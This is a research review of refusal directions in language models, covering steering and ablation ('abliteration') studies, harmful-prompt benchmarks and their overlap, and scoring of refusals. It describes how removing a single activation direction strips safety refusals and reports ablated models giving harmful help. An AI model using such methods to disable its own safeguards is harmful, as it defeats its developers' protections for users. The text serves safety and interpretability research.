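They trained directions to come close to this standard and found several that affected refusal more than random vectors did, although each new one had a weaker effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing each additional direction reduced refusal further, with diminishing returns. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain. This is the paper's best evidence that the trained directions carry different parts of refusal.

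This evidence is not conclusive, however. The team trained all the directions on the same target responses, which they had produced by steering with the difference-in-means direction, and they acknowledge that using one set of targets may have kept the directions from being fully distinct. Two directions could also have no effect on each other and still feed the same later step. Cheng and colleagues found that quite different steering vectors work through mostly the same connections, which makes this a real possibility.

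### Harmfulness and refusal

A direction could also control refusal indirectly, by changing how the model represents the request. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tries to distinguish this from a direct effect on refusal in three open-weight chat models. It compares the activation at the last token of the user's request with the activation at the end of the chat template, just before the answer begins.

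Because harmfulness and refusal usually go together, the team looked at the exceptions: harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused. For each activation **h** they computed

*s* = cos(**h**, average of refused harmful prompts) − cos(**h**, average of answered harmless prompts).

A positive score means the activation is closer to those of refused harmful prompts. At the end of the request, harmful prompts mostly scored above zero and harmless ones below, whether or not the model refused. At the end of the template, the scores instead tracked whether the model refused. So when a model refuses a harmless request, its activations may already represent the request as harmless.

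The team then estimated a harmfulness direction at the first of these positions and a refusal direction at the second. Adding either one made models refuse harmless prompts. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, but in Llama 2 and Qwen2 the harmfulness direction was much less effective. The average cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1 in Llama 2, but the directions came from different tokens, and low similarity is weak evidence on its own.

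A second experiment is more convincing. After each request, the team asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. The model normally answers "No" for harmless requests. Adding the harmfulness direction shifted these answers to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. These differences would be hard to explain if the two directions represented the same thing.

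The experiment provides less evidence about what the refusal direction does represent. "No" is the correct answer for a harmless request, but it is also a negative word, so a direction that merely favoured negative wording would give much the same result. Zhao and colleagues describe the direction as carrying surface-level signals of refusal.

They found a similar separation without steering. Some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal) lowered the refusal score but left the harmfulness score high. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness score as well.

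These results are compatible with the narrow claim. If a model first represents a request as harmful and then turns this into a refusal, steering at either stage can make it refuse. The results fit less well with the 2024 finding that harmful and harmless prompts already separate along the refusal direction in base models, which don't reliably refuse. The difference may come from how each team estimated its direction. The 2024 team contrasted harmful prompts with harmless ones, whereas Zhao and colleagues defined refusal by what the model did.

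### Refusals for different reasons

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* estimated a direction for each of eleven categories of prompts. Some categories concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech and help with crime. Others contain requests that are beyond the model's abilities, treat it as a human being, or leave out information it needs to answer. One consists of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

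In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and policy and one for missing abilities or information. Yet adding any one of them had nearly the same effect. The test used 100 prompts that a model should refuse and 100 benign ones, chosen so that the unsteered model handled exactly half of each group correctly. The table gives the range across the eleven directions, and its last column shows the effect of removing a single direction estimated from all the categories together.

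| Model | Benign prompts refused after adding a category's direction | Refusals of harmful prompts lost after removing a category's direction | Refusals lost after removing the mixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 93–100% | 0–14.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70–100% | 14.1–39.1% | 69.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 47–100% | 0.9–73.5% | 87.1% |

The low values for Llama and Qwen in the first column both come from the direction for incomplete requests. Otherwise the models refused at least 85% of the benign prompts and nearly all the prompts they should refuse. Accuracy stayed close to 50% throughout because the models refused almost everything. The paper describes this as a single control shared by all eleven directions. But when a model refuses almost everything, the test is unlikely to reveal differences between directions. The paper also reports that refusal rose somewhat more gradually with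 several of the non-safety directions, and direction **c** in the drawing behaves similarly.

The directions differed more in the wording they produced. The direction derived from requests that treat the model as human led to refusals that stressed its lack of human experience. The one from incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion, and the safety directions led to talk of harm and illegality.

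Removing most single-category directions had little effect on refusals of the pooled test prompts, while removing the mixed direction had a large effect in all three models. According to the paper's discussion, removing the main safety direction made refusals of safety prompts collapse. That is hard to reconcile with its pooled results, where removing this direction ended only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals. The mixed direction's effect suggests that the categories have something in common, but a direction from a single category does not isolate it well.

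Using a sparse autoencoder, the paper found a small core of features shared by many categories of refusal and a long tail of features specific to one or a few. Directions rebuilt from these features closely matched the originals, with average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97. One possible explanation is that each category's direction is a different mixture of shared and specific features, and that combining categories cancels out much of the specific part.

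Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions were fairly similar across categories of risk, while harmfulness directions varied. This conflicts with the eleven-category study less than it appears to, because all of Zhao's categories involved harm. The eleven-category study also found that safety directions resembled each other more than they resembled the other directions.

Differences in subject matter may explain some of the distance between categories. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* with 213 sets of four matched prompts. In each set, one prompt calls for refusal because the model can't know the answer, and another because answering would be unsafe or violate someone's privacy. For example, two requests for a phone number might differ only in whether they name an invented person or a real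 one whose number is private. The other two are close variants that the model should answer. They tested three models and a further-trained version of each, and kept only the sets that all six handled as intended.

Subtracting the activations for each answerable variant from those for its refused counterpart gives one direction for lack of knowledge and another for safety. The highest cosine similarity between them at any layer was 0.70 to 0.79, well above the typical value in the eleven-category study. This suggests that unmatched prompts make the kinds of refusal look more different than they are, although the two studies define their categories differently and the comparison is between a maximum and a typical value.

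Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction's length lies along a common axis halfway between them, and that 0.32 to 0.39 is perpendicular to it. These numbers add no evidence beyond the cosine similarity, because they can be calculated from it. For two directions of length 1 with cosine similarity *c*, the part along the halfway axis is √((1 + *c*)/2) and the perpendicular part is √((1 − *c*)/2). With *c* = 0.70, these are 0.92 and 0.39. Even two perpendicular directions would each have 0.71 of their length along the common axis.

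In their transfer test, a classifier trained to recognise safety refusals from the activations recognised knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The part the two kinds of refusal share therefore seems more prominent in safety refusals, while knowledge refusals also have features of their own.

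The two kinds diverge sharply in the last layers, where the common direction favours words such as "sorry" and "regret", and the difference between the two separates words like "presently" from words like "illegal" and "privacy". The team proposes that models first commit to refusing and then specify the reason. Steering gives this some support, since adding either direction generally increased refusal, and the parts specific to each changed the stated reason. But the increase was small in Gemma, and the evidence for the order comes mainly from reading activations, which shows when information can be detected, not necessarily when a decision happens.

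### How many directions are enough

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* asks how many directions reliable control requires. It defines the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number *t* for which control improves up to *t* directions and levels off after that. If *S*(*k*) is the success rate when steering with *k* directions at once, then

*S*(*k* + 1) ≥ *S*(*k*) for *k* below *t*, and *S*(*k*) ≈ *S*(*t*) for *k* at or above *t*.

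Whether the directions are added or removed, a response counts as a success only if the behaviour changes as intended and the text remains coherent, so a method can't score well by breaking the model.

The paper tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. For refusals that result from safety training, one direction was enough in both models, and adding more made almost no difference. All three methods of extracting the directions gave comparable control in the Qwen model, as did two of the three in the Llama model.

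Refusal can have a steering dimensionality of one and also a five-dimensional cone. Steering dimensionality is the smallest number of directions needed to steer refusal, while the dimension of a cone is the largest number of perpendicular directions that can bound a region in which every direction steers refusal. In the drawing, the steering dimensionality is one and the cone has two dimensions.

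Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing several independent directions from Gemma 2 2B reduced refusal further than removing one. The steering-dimensionality paper found no such gain. It used other models and extracted its directions from activations instead of optimising them, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

It also conflicts with the weak effect of removing single-category directions. The choice of prompts is a plausible explanation for this conflict. The steering-dimensionality paper followed Arditi and colleagues in contrasting harmful prompts in general with harmless ones, which should produce a direction closer to the mixed one.

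The paper studied refusal outside safety by pairing harmless questions with an instruction to refuse every request. Five directions were not enough for this kind of refusal. In the Llama model, adding directions beyond the third brought little improvement with one extraction method, and removing the directions did not stop refusal in any of the four test settings. In the Qwen model, removing them changed refusal but damaged the text. Removing the safety directions also did little to stop refusals under this instruction.

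This limits what the 2024 necessity test can show. A direction may be necessary for refusals that come from safety training even if the model can still refuse without it when told to. It is less clear that general refusal is more complex, because the paper estimated its safety directions by comparing prompts and its general directions by comparing responses, so the method changed along with the behaviour. Five directions found by comparing responses may fail where five better-chosen ones, or even one, would succeed. Each test also used only 50 questions per setting.

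Son and colleagues found that safety and non-safety refusals have much in common, but the non-safety refusals they studied came from a lack of knowledge, not from an instruction. They also measured similarity and the effect of adding directions, whereas the clearest failures here came from removing them. The two papers therefore do not directly contradict each other.

### Models that reason before answering

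In a reasoning model, the chain of thought also affects whether the model refuses. *Beyond a Single Direction* tested this in a small DeepSeek model trained to reason on a larger model's output. Steering against the refusal direction reversed 39% of refusals when the original chain of thought was kept, 70% when there was none, and 94% when the model wrote a new one under steering. Using that new chain of thought without further steering reversed 48%.

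The 94% result shows that one direction can still control refusal almost completely in this model, provided the model's reasoning can change. The narrow claim therefore holds here, though much of the direction's effect comes through the text the model writes.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four reasoning models, including the same DeepSeek model. They generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers from each chain, then scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If one chain of thought always led to refusal and another always to compliance, the standard deviation of the scores would be 0 within each chain and 0.5 across the two. If refusal were determined before the reasoning began, fixing the chain of thought would not reduce the standard deviation.

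Fixing the chain of thought substantially reduced the variation in all four models. In OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation fell to 0.003, so the reasoning almost completely determined the outcome. But this model refused most prompts regardless, so its variation was already low.

The team then looked at prompts for which different chains of thought led to different outcomes. In the DeepSeek model, the first sentence of the chain often determined the outcome, and two openings with nearly the same meaning could consistently lead to opposite results. The same openings had broadly similar effects in another model distilled from the same teacher. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was determined more gradually, but that model is also larger and had explicit safety training, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

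Yamaguchi and colleagues also ablated a refusal direction. Harmful compliance rose in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and performance on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5–30% of its original level. The compliance results are not directly comparable with the 94% in *Beyond a Single Direction*, although they look worse for a single direction. The 94% counts refusals that stopped, while the score used by Yamaguchi and colleagues also depends on how specific and convincing the answer is. Yamaguchi and colleagues also removed the direction, whereas the other study pushed against it. The loss of ability is the more important difference from 2024, when ablation left most test scores almost unchanged. In reasoning models, one direction seems harder to separate from the rest of what the model does.

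### Diffusion models and other languages

Masked diffusion models start with a response made of blanks and fill it in over repeated passes, rather than writing from left to right. During each pass, every token can draw on every other. Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) adapted the 2024 method to three such models in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They found that a single direction had a large effect on refusal, which they describe as approximately one-dimensional in these models.

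The architecture changes where a model holds the relevant information. In a left-to-right model, activations at the tokens before a request can't reflect what it says, because the model computes them without seeing it. In the two LLaDA diffusion models, some template markers before the request yielded directions that worked about as well as those from markers after it. In the third model, MMaDA, removing a direction taken from almost anywhere reduced safety. MMaDA also refused much less before any intervention, so it provides weaker evidence of a specific refusal direction. The main experiment only removed directions from the activations, so it tested only whether they were necessary for refusal.

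Shnaidman and colleagues also estimated refusal directions in English and Chinese in a diffusion model trained on both. The directions transferred strongly between the two, which suggests that this model's refusals depend on something more general than English phrases of apology. Both languages have abundant training text, so the result may not extend to languages with much less.

The refusal direction from a diffusion model did not transfer reliably to Llama 3 8B, which generates text from left to right. The team attributes this to differences in how the two architectures represent safety constraints. But separately trained models may not represent the same concept along the same axes, so the transfer could fail even if refusal were a single direction in each model.

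## The published prompt sets

A refusal direction depends on the prompts used to estimate it, and most researchers take these prompts from a few published collections. Many of the collections share a style, and some borrow prompts from each other. Estimating a direction on one collection and testing it on another may therefore be an easier test than it appears.

### The sets in common use

AdvBench is the oldest of the widely used sets of harmful prompts. A team led by Andy Zou released it in July 2023 with a paper on strings of text that make models answer harmful requests. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) describes it as 520 short instructions on subjects such as malware, fraud, weapons and disinformation, with no formal categories. The original paper has 500 instructions, but most later researchers use a redistributed version with 520.

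HarmBench followed in 2024. It includes a classifier for judging the answers, so that automated attacks on models can be compared under the same conditions. JailbreakBench, from the same year, pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a benign counterpart. Some of the harmful requests come from AdvBench and HarmBench. StrongREJECT is best known for its scoring method. SORRY-Bench spreads its prompts evenly over a long list of categories.

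Two other sets test for over-refusal. Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest by hand, with safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and some unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench is much larger, and language models both generated its prompts and checked that they were harmless. For ordinary harmless requests, researchers often use Alpaca, which a Stanford team made in 2023 to train models to follow instructions.

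| Set | Prompts | Coverage | Origin | Licence and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 harmful | No formal categories | Written and labelled by its authors | MIT, open |
| HarmBench | 510 harmful, including 200 plain text requests | 7 categories | Written mainly for the set | MIT, open |
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful, 100 benign | 10 categories based on OpenAI's usage policies | New prompts and reused ones | MIT, open |
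| StrongREJECT | 313 harmful | 6 categories | New prompts and reused ones | MIT, open |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 harmful | 44 categories | Built largely from earlier sets | Own terms, gated |
| XSTest | 250 safe, 200 unsafe | 10 types of safe prompt | Written by its authors | CC BY 4.0, open |
| OR-Bench | About 80,000 borderline, with a harder subset of about 1,000 | 10 categories | Generated and checked by models | CC BY 4.0, open |
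| Alpaca | About 52,000 general instructions | No harm categories | Generated by an OpenAI model | CC BY-NC 4.0, open |

The MIT licence allows almost any reuse, CC BY requires credit, and CC BY-NC also rules out commercial use. These licences govern copying but do not restrict who can obtain the prompts. SORRY-Bench also requires users to request access and accept its terms. A team that combines gated and open prompts might not be allowed to republish the combined set, but it can list which prompts it used.

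### Why researchers reuse published prompts

Using the same prompts makes results easier to compare. Arditi and colleagues tested abliteration on the 159 plain requests in HarmBench's test set and scored the answers with HarmBench's own classifier, so they could compare their results with those of earlier attacks. But other conditions, such as the system prompt, must also match. The classifier counted 22.6% of the altered Llama 2 7B's answers as successful attacks when the model had its default system prompt, and 79.9% when it had none.

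Researchers who reuse published prompts also don't have to write new harmful requests. A prompt that has been public since 2023 gives an attacker very little help, though a steered model's answer to it may still be dangerous.

The third benefit is that other people have already examined the prompts. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) counts more than 5,700 papers that cite AdvBench, HarmBench or one of their main derivatives, including StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench and SORRY-Bench. With that many users, someone is likely to notice faults that the creators missed, whereas a new private set has not had this outside scrutiny. However, a fault in AdvBench can also affect many papers at once.

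### Narrow coverage and unchecked labels

AdvBench predates all the reasoning models discussed so far, and its short, direct requests are only one way to ask for something harmful. Young and Moody reviewed thirteen sets of malicious-code requests published between July 2023 and October 2025. AdvBench and JailbreakBench are among them, although only 129 of AdvBench's prompts and about ten of JailbreakBench's are requests for code. Ten of the thirteen sets consist entirely of single requests with single answers, and only one spreads a harmful aim over several turns of conversation.

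The number of prompts in a set is a poor measure of its variety. MalwareBench has 3,520 prompts, made by applying eleven rewording methods to 320 requests. CySecBench, the largest set in the review, has 12,662 prompts, which language models wrote from 657 terms, or about 19 prompts per term. Testing a direction on thousands of prompts may therefore cover only a few hundred different requests.

The mix of prompts in a set also affects the overall refusal rate. On RMCBench, another of the sets, eleven models refused 40.36% of requests written in ordinary language but only 11.52% of those that included code to work from, for an overall rate of 28.71%. The same models would have had a lower overall rate on a set with a larger share of prompts containing code. Young and Moody conclude that refusal rates from different sets are not directly comparable. The same applies to steering effects measured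 on different sets.

Labels are another weakness. The AdvBench team alone decided which of its prompts were harmful, and no set in the review reports how often independent raters agreed on its refusal labels. Some creators compared automated judgements with human ones. JailbreakBench includes 300 human-labelled examples for this purpose, but these test how well an automated judge classifies responses and give little evidence of whether each prompt belongs in the set.

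A few random labelling errors do less damage to a refusal direction than a consistent bias shared by everyone who labelled the prompts. Suppose that 10% of the prompts in a harmful set are ordinary harmless ones, mislabelled at random. The average for the harmful set then moves a tenth of the way towards the harmless average, and a difference-in-means of (3, 4) becomes (2.7, 3.6), which is shorter but points the same way. If the mislabelled prompts were instead mainly harmless ones about weapons, the average would also move towards weapons as a subject, and the direction would change.

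*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate way to choose prompts. MLCommons is a consortium that develops benchmarks for AI systems. The team ran about 12,000 public prompts on twelve models and kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two. Within each of eleven hazard categories, they ranked the prompts by how many models had answered safely and kept the top 75. Two people then picked 24 from each category, favouring short and clear requests, for a total of 264.

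This procedure removes prompts that every model handles safely, as well as many that most models answer unsafely. It suits a benchmark that tests whether an attack can break a working safeguard. But the remaining prompts are not a random sample of harmful requests, as Maple and colleagues acknowledge, so a refusal rate measured on them does not estimate how often a model refuses harmful requests in general. The selection also relies on an automated evaluator. If the evaluator wrongly flags two safe answers to a prompt, that prompt can pass the first filter even if it drew no unsafe answers.

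The team checked the evaluator against 859 human-labelled responses. Nine people independently labelled the first 40, and their agreement score on whether a response was unsafe was 0.88. A single person labelled each of the others. This is more validation than is reported for most sets in the code review, but the agreement score covers less than 5% of the responses.

### When fitting and test prompts overlap

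Researchers who want more variety often combine several sets. For their study of reasoning models, Yamaguchi and colleagues took 200 prompts from HarmBench, 520 from AdvBench, 440 from SORRY-Bench, 500 from the harder part of OR-Bench and 313 from StrongREJECT. These add up to 1,973. After the team removed prompts that appeared in more than one set, 1,946 remained. (They later added 500 borderline prompts from the rest of OR-Bench for the analysis of variation between chains of thought, because some models refused most of the original pool.)

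The 27 removed prompts are only 1.4% of the total, but leaving them in would have weakened the test of the refusal direction. The team randomly assigned three quarters of the prompts to estimating the direction and the rest to testing it. If one copy of a prompt was in the test group, there would have been about a 75% chance that the other copy was used to estimate the direction.

A direction tends to look better on prompts that helped to produce it. To see why, split a harmful prompt's activation into the average for harmful prompts, **m**, and whatever is peculiar to that prompt, **e**(*p*):

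**x**(*p*) = **m** + **e**(*p*)

The difference-in-means direction averages over all the harmful prompts used for fitting, so it contains **e**(*p*)/|*H*| for each such prompt *p*. This adds |**e**(*p*)|²/|*H*|, which is always positive, to the dot product of that prompt's activation with the direction. A new prompt's peculiarities have no systematic relation to those in the average, so their contribution tends to be close to zero.

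Suppose there are 128 harmful prompts, the part of each activation specific to its prompt has length 16, and the average harmful and harmless activations are 5 apart. Reusing a prompt that helped compute the difference-in-means then adds 16²/128 = 2 to its dot product with the difference-in-means. The dot products of the two averages differ by 5² = 25, so the increase is 8% of that gap. Ablation also removes a little of what is specific to the reused prompt, so it may work better there than on a new prompt.

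Near-copies can distort the results much more. If ten of the 128 prompts are nearly identical, the average includes what is peculiar to them about ten times. This raises the score of a test prompt that closely resembles them by about 20, almost as much as the gap of 25 between the averages. Removing exact duplicates leaves these near-copies in the set.

Many prompts in AdvBench are nearly identical. Golchin and Wetter, who work at the data company Labelbox, compared every pair of prompts within each set. They count more than 45% of AdvBench as near-identical at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% as almost exact copies at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems they used as a baseline. At the same threshold, 16% of HarmBench's prompts were duplicates, far fewer than in AdvBench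 but more than the 3.5% in its GSM8K sample.

The exact percentages depend on the similarity measure and the threshold, and Golchin and Wetter note that no threshold is generally accepted. The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to AdvBench, because short commands have fewer words that can differ than mathematics problems do. But length alone does not easily explain the high share at 0.95 and above.

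These figures allow a rough estimate of how many test prompts in the reasoning-model study closely match a prompt in the fitting group. The deduplication that Yamaguchi and colleagues describe covers prompts shared between sets, not near-copies within one. If 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts have a close match, that is 234 prompts. About 58 of them would fall into the test group, and at least 44 of those would have a match in the fitting group, or about 9% of the roughly 486 test prompts. The share could be higher in the subset the team used to test ablation, which contained only prompts that all four models normally refused.

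The overlap probably does not undermine the study's main conclusion about steering, because it would make ablation look more effective, and the team found ablation less reliable than in ordinary chat models. The same overlap would be more worrying in a study that claimed a new method worked unusually well.

Arditi and colleagues estimated their directions from AdvBench, HarmBench and two smaller harmful sets, and tested them on JailbreakBench and HarmBench's test portion. Because JailbreakBench borrows from both AdvBench and HarmBench, they filtered the fitting and selection prompts to avoid overlap with the test prompts. They used different harmless prompts for fitting and testing, but took both from Alpaca, so the two groups were of the same kind.

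Researchers can reduce the remaining overlap between the fitting and test sets by grouping similar prompts and putting each group entirely in one set. They can also hold out a whole collection or category for testing. These stricter splits usually leave fewer prompts for fitting, but they better test whether a direction works on requests unlike those used to find it.

### Alarming wording

Test prompts can share a style with the fitting prompts even when none of them closely resembles a fitting prompt. Golchin and Wetter looked at the 40 most common words, word pairs and three-word phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench combined. They found far more openly alarming language than they would expect from someone trying to get past a safeguard. Some of it is alarming in itself, such as "steal", while phrases such as "without getting caught" use ordinary words but reveal a bad purpose. They argue that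 real attackers avoid such wording because it makes a refusal more likely.

The evidence for the pattern is stronger than the evidence for the comparison with real attackers. Readers can check the pattern by counting words in the two sets, but the paper bases its account of how attackers behave mainly on earlier literature and general reasoning, not a sample of real requests. Some people with harmful aims probably ask bluntly. Plainly harmful prompts are also useful for checking whether a model refuses the obvious cases, but they become a problem when researchers use them to find out what refusal depends on.

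In a simplified model, activations hold two numbers: how harmful a request is and how alarming its wording is. Prompts from a set like AdvBench average (1, 1), and ordinary instructions from Alpaca average (0, 0). The difference-in-means direction is therefore (1, 1), which weights harm and wording equally. A harmful request in calm language, (1, 0), has a dot product of 1 with this direction, and so does a harmless request with an alarming word, (0, 1), such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

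Changing the harmless prompts changes the direction. If half of them contain alarming words, their average becomes (0, 0.5) and the difference-in-means is (1, 0.5). The harmful request still scores 1, but the harmless one now scores 0.5. If all the harmless prompts are worded as alarmingly as the harmful ones, the direction becomes (1, 0) and alarming wording no longer affects the score. This is a reason to include prompts like XSTest's among the harmless prompts. Researchers who use XSTest this way need other prompts to test for over-refusal, because XSTest was used to compute the direction.

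The tests for sufficiency and necessity cannot distinguish between the two explanations if all the harmful prompts use alarming words and none of the harmless ones do. A model trained to refuse mainly by recognising alarming words would refuse when researchers added a direction for those words, and stop refusing when they removed it. Testing on JailbreakBench after fitting the direction on AdvBench and HarmBench may not reveal the problem, because some JailbreakBench prompts come from those sets.

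None of this proves that the known refusal directions represent wording. Zhao and colleagues found that persuasive rewording sometimes lowered their harmfulness score. This could be because wording contributes to the score, or because rewording changes how the model interprets the request. A more direct test would measure a direction's effect on all four combinations of harmful or harmless content and alarming or calm language. A direction that worked mainly on alarmingly worded prompts, whatever their content, would be a poor basis for a safeguard because it would make the model refuse more harmless requests and would miss harmful requests in calm language.

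### Open, gated and private prompts

Once prompts are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or because the prompts are in text collected from the web. Researchers call this contamination. Maple and colleagues warn that it can raise a model's score without making the model more robust. A model might refuse an AdvBench prompt because it has learned that prompt, while still answering a similar request it has not seen.

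Contamination can distort a refusal direction as well as a benchmark score. If a model saw AdvBench prompts with refusals during training, a direction estimated from them may partly reflect familiarity with those prompts. Alpaca is a training dataset, so a model may also have learned its instructions, but with answers instead of refusals. The contrast between the two sets could then include differences in how the model learned each. Outsiders can rarely check this, because many developers of open-weight models do not publish their training data, but testing the direction on recently written prompts about the same subjects would give some indication.

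Restricting access reduces the risk, but few creators have done so. Young and Moody state that all thirteen sets in their review are fully open, without gates. However, they also report that one set, MOCHA, has its test prompts behind a gate and that researchers have to request the training prompts from its creators. Most of the sets are open, so the review's broader point holds. Five have no licence on their main pages, and none has a documented policy for removing material after a complaint.

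Young and Moody present their own gated collection of malicious-code prompts as a model for others, and they disclose this interest. They argue that a gate makes bulk copying harder for people who want to misuse the prompts. This is plausible for a new set, but they give no evidence that gates have reduced misuse. A gate would now achieve little for AdvBench, which has circulated freely since 2023. SORRY-Bench also has numbered versions, so a paper needs to state which one it used if others are to repeat the work.

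MLCommons splits the prompts in its wider safety benchmark, more than 24,000 for each supported language, between a public practice set and a private test set. The 264 prompts in its jailbreak benchmark came from the public set, so contamination remains possible. The team plans to use the private set in later releases. MLCommons already withholds the reworded versions it used as attacks, but keeps full records for authorised auditors and researchers.

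Private prompts can leak during testing, because a company that hosts a model may keep what users send. Partly for this reason, Maple and colleagues tested only open-weight models, which gave them more control over what happened to the prompts. Steering researchers who run models on their own machines have the same control. Private prompts are also harder to criticise. Golchin and Wetter could count the near-copies in AdvBench because anyone can download it, but only approved reviewers can check a private set for the same fault.

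## How refusal and harm are scored

Even with well-chosen prompts, a refusal rate is only as accurate as the labels on the responses. A steering experiment can produce thousands of responses, so researchers usually label them with software. Some search for stock refusal phrases, some use a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text, and some prompt a general-purpose language model to judge the responses. These methods often disagree, partly because they measure different things.

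### Three questions about one response

Suppose a bakery trains its chatbot to keep a biscuit recipe secret, and a customer asks for it. The recipe stands in for harmful content.

| Response | Did the model refuse? | Did it give recipe content? | Is the recipe correct and usable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't share that." | Yes | No | No recipe |
| "As an AI, I shouldn't say," followed by the full recipe | Only at first | Yes | Yes |
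| "Ginger has flavoured biscuits for centuries." | In effect | No | No recipe |
| "Of course! Here is the full recipe:" and nothing more | No | No | No recipe |
| "Flour ginger flour ginger flour flour" | No | Only stray words | No |
| A full recipe with salt in place of the sugar | No | Yes | No |

A single label of "refused" or "complied" fits only the first row well. If researchers count every response that isn't a refusal as a leaked recipe, they include the empty promise and the repeated words. Counting every response without a recipe as a refusal makes a steered model that produces only gibberish look perfectly safe.

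Arditi and colleagues scored refusal and safety separately on harmful requests. The two scores sometimes diverged. When asked to prove that the Earth is flat, an abliterated Llama 3 70B did not refuse, but explained that the Earth is round. An abliterated Qwen 72B began with a stock refusal but then gave harmful help.

Neither score measures coherence. *INSEP* (2026), which proposes a defence against abliteration, measures it by having a judge answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the response refuses, whether it is coherent, and whether it directly attempts the request. A different model scores harm, so one model's mistakes don't affect both results. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) uses one label with four values (complete refusal, partial refusal, no refusal and failure), which also separates gibberish from refusals.

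### Matching stock phrases

Phrase matching takes little compute and always gives the same label to the same text. The 2024 study used twelve phrases, including "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and counted a response as a refusal if any of them appeared anywhere in it. The version in *INSEP* has 23 phrases and searches only the first 150 characters, so a response that apologises after that point can count as a refusal in the 2024 study but not in *INSEP*.

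Both would count the reply with "As an AI, I shouldn't say" as a refusal even though the recipe follows, and neither would count the evasive remark about the history of ginger as one. A reply that opened with "I'm sorry to hear your last batch burned" and then gave the recipe would also count as a refusal.

These errors can be large. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, compared a list of 31 phrases with human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. The list identified only 53 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the missed refusals were worded indirectly. It also wrongly flagged four non-refusals. It therefore gave a refusal rate of 28.5%, compared with 47% by human labels. GPT-4o, used as a judge, identified 84 of the refusals and wrongly flagged two non-refusals, for a rate of 43%.

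Steering also changes how models word their refusals, so the undercount can differ with and without steering and distort the comparison. If steering makes a model replace indirect refusals with "I cannot", the measured refusal rate rises even though the model refuses no more often than before.

### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier reads a response, usually with its prompt, and labels it safe or unsafe. Arditi and colleagues used Meta's Llama Guard 2, which checks for eleven categories of content, such as violent crime, hate and breaches of privacy. The label depends on which categories the classifier covers. For example, Llama Guard 2 might flag a response that reveals a bakery's secret recipe under intellectual property, but a classifier without that category would have no reason to.

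A "safe" label also doesn't mean that the model refused. The plain refusal, the remark about ginger and the repeated words all count as safe. Classifiers can also wrongly flag text that is on a dangerous subject but doesn't answer the request. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that several classifiers rated irrelevant replies, repetitions of the prompt and empty promises as harmful. Some of these classifiers missed harmful content that a model had presented as a cautionary example.

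### Language models as judges

A language-model judge is more flexible than a phrase list because it can follow instructions about borderline cases, but those instructions partly determine the result. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gives its judge written rules. A response counts as compliance if it provides the requested content, even after a disclaimer or within a fictional story. It counts as a refusal if it stays on the subject but contains nothing usable, and as ambiguous if it answers an unclear, harmless request with a question.

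Ambiguous responses stay in the total but count as neither refusal nor compliance. If a model refuses 10 of 100 harmless prompts and responds ambiguously to 20, its over-refusal rate is 10%, compared with 12.5% if the ambiguous responses are excluded. A steering intervention that made many responses ambiguous could therefore lower the rates of both over-refusal and harmful compliance, making the model look better calibrated when it had only become less clear. Reporting the share of ambiguous responses would reveal this.

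Judges don't always follow their instructions. Yang and colleagues tested a judge instructed to treat an affirmative opening without harmful content as safe, but it still gave such responses an average harm score of 0.961 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the bakery example, it would probably count "Of course! Here is the full recipe:" as a leak.

### Two tests of the scorers

*HarmMetric Eval* tests nearly 20 scorers on more than 3,500 pairs of prompts and responses. A response counts as harmful only if some part of it is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for carrying it out. Each prompt comes with four harmful responses, three safe ones, and five that are irrelevant or useless. A scorer gets 0 for a prompt unless it rates all four harmful responses above all three safe ones. If it does, it gets 1 when its lowest rating for a harmful response is above its highest rating for an irrelevant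 or useless one, 0.75 when the two ratings are equal, and 0.5 when the harmful response is rated lower. The final score is the average over all prompts.

| Kind of scorer | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap and similarity | 0.823 | 0.151 |
| Language-model judge | 0.750 | 0.507 |
| Safety classifier | 0.613 | 0.112 |
| Phrase matching | 0.005 | 0.000 |

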